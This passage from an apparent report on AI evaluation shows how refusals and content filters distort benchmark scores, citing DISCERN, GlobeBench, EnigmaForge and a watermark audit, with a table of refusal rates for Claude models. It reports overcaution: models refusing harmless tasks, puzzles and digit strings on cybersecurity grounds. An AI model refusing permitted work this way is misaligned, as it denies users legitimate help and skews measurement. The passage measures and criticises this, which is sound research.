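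The same problem arose outside medicine in *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of the 32 task families and no task in 16 others. The refused tasks were not clearly harder than the rest. *DISCERN* reports no overall score for the model, because an average over the remaining tasks would be a score on a different test.

#### Filters and the ranking of models

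*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, shows how refusals affect a comparison between model versions. Anthropic's service gave cybersecurity as the reason for nearly all the refusals, though its filters can also block harmless work.

| Model | Refused | Passed, of items answered | Passed, of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% | 7.3% |
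| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% | 26.3% |

Fable 5.1 appears three times as good as Fable 5 if refusals count as failures, but the two did equally well on the items each answered. Those items differed, so this doesn't prove that the versions were equally able, but the drop in refusals clearly accounts for much of the apparent progress.

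In *EnigmaForge* (2026), where the question is hidden in a story, a content filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. GPT-6 Astra had no filter blocks on the same test, so a model can have strict limits on cyber requests and still accept harmless puzzles. The test doesn't show how such limits affect security researchers, whose legitimate requests are much closer to the ones OpenAI wants Astra to refuse.

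Sometimes it is hard to guess what triggers a refusal. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers sent Fable 5.1 harmless prompts made of digits and words, and the service refused some of them for cybersecurity reasons. It refused 44% of requests containing forty digits separated by spaces, but none when the spaces were removed. The researchers repeated some of the tests in November and got no refusals.
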